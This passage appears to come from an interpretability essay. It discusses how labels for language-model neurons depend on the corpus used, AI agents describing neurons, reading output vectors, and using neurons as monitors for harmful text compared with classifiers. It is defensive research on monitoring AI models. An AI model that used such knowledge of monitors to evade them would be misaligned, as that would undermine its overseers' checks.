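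Using neurons leaves the third claim about transfer, that labels stay correct on other text, as uncertain as before. Researchers usually label a neuron from the passages that activate it, so the label can depend on which corpus they use. Suppose a neuron responds to both Colorado and tornadoes. If tornadoes account for one in ten of its strong activations on real text, a random set of 20 strong examples will include at least one tornado about 88% of the time. If they account for one in 200 on text sampled from the model, the chance is about 10%, and the label will probably be just "Colorado".

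Even a very large corpus may not show everything a neuron responds to. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate and describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A language model could use these descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions also made it possible to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. But the comparison passages were random, which made the test easier than one that used inactive passages similar to the active ones.

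A neuron's output vector is fixed, so reading it is a check that depends less on the choice of text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description, based on what activates the neuron, doesn't mention John. The output vector helps show what a neuron contributes, but a monitor also depends on when the neuron is active, which still has to be measured on real text.

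Neurons have had mixed results for monitoring so far. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A researcher with enough labelled real text may do better to train a classifier. Without enough labelled text, neurons are a useful alternative to a failed dictionary. The researcher can correct a neuron's label just by inspecting more text, but would have to fit the dictionary again to add a missing latent.
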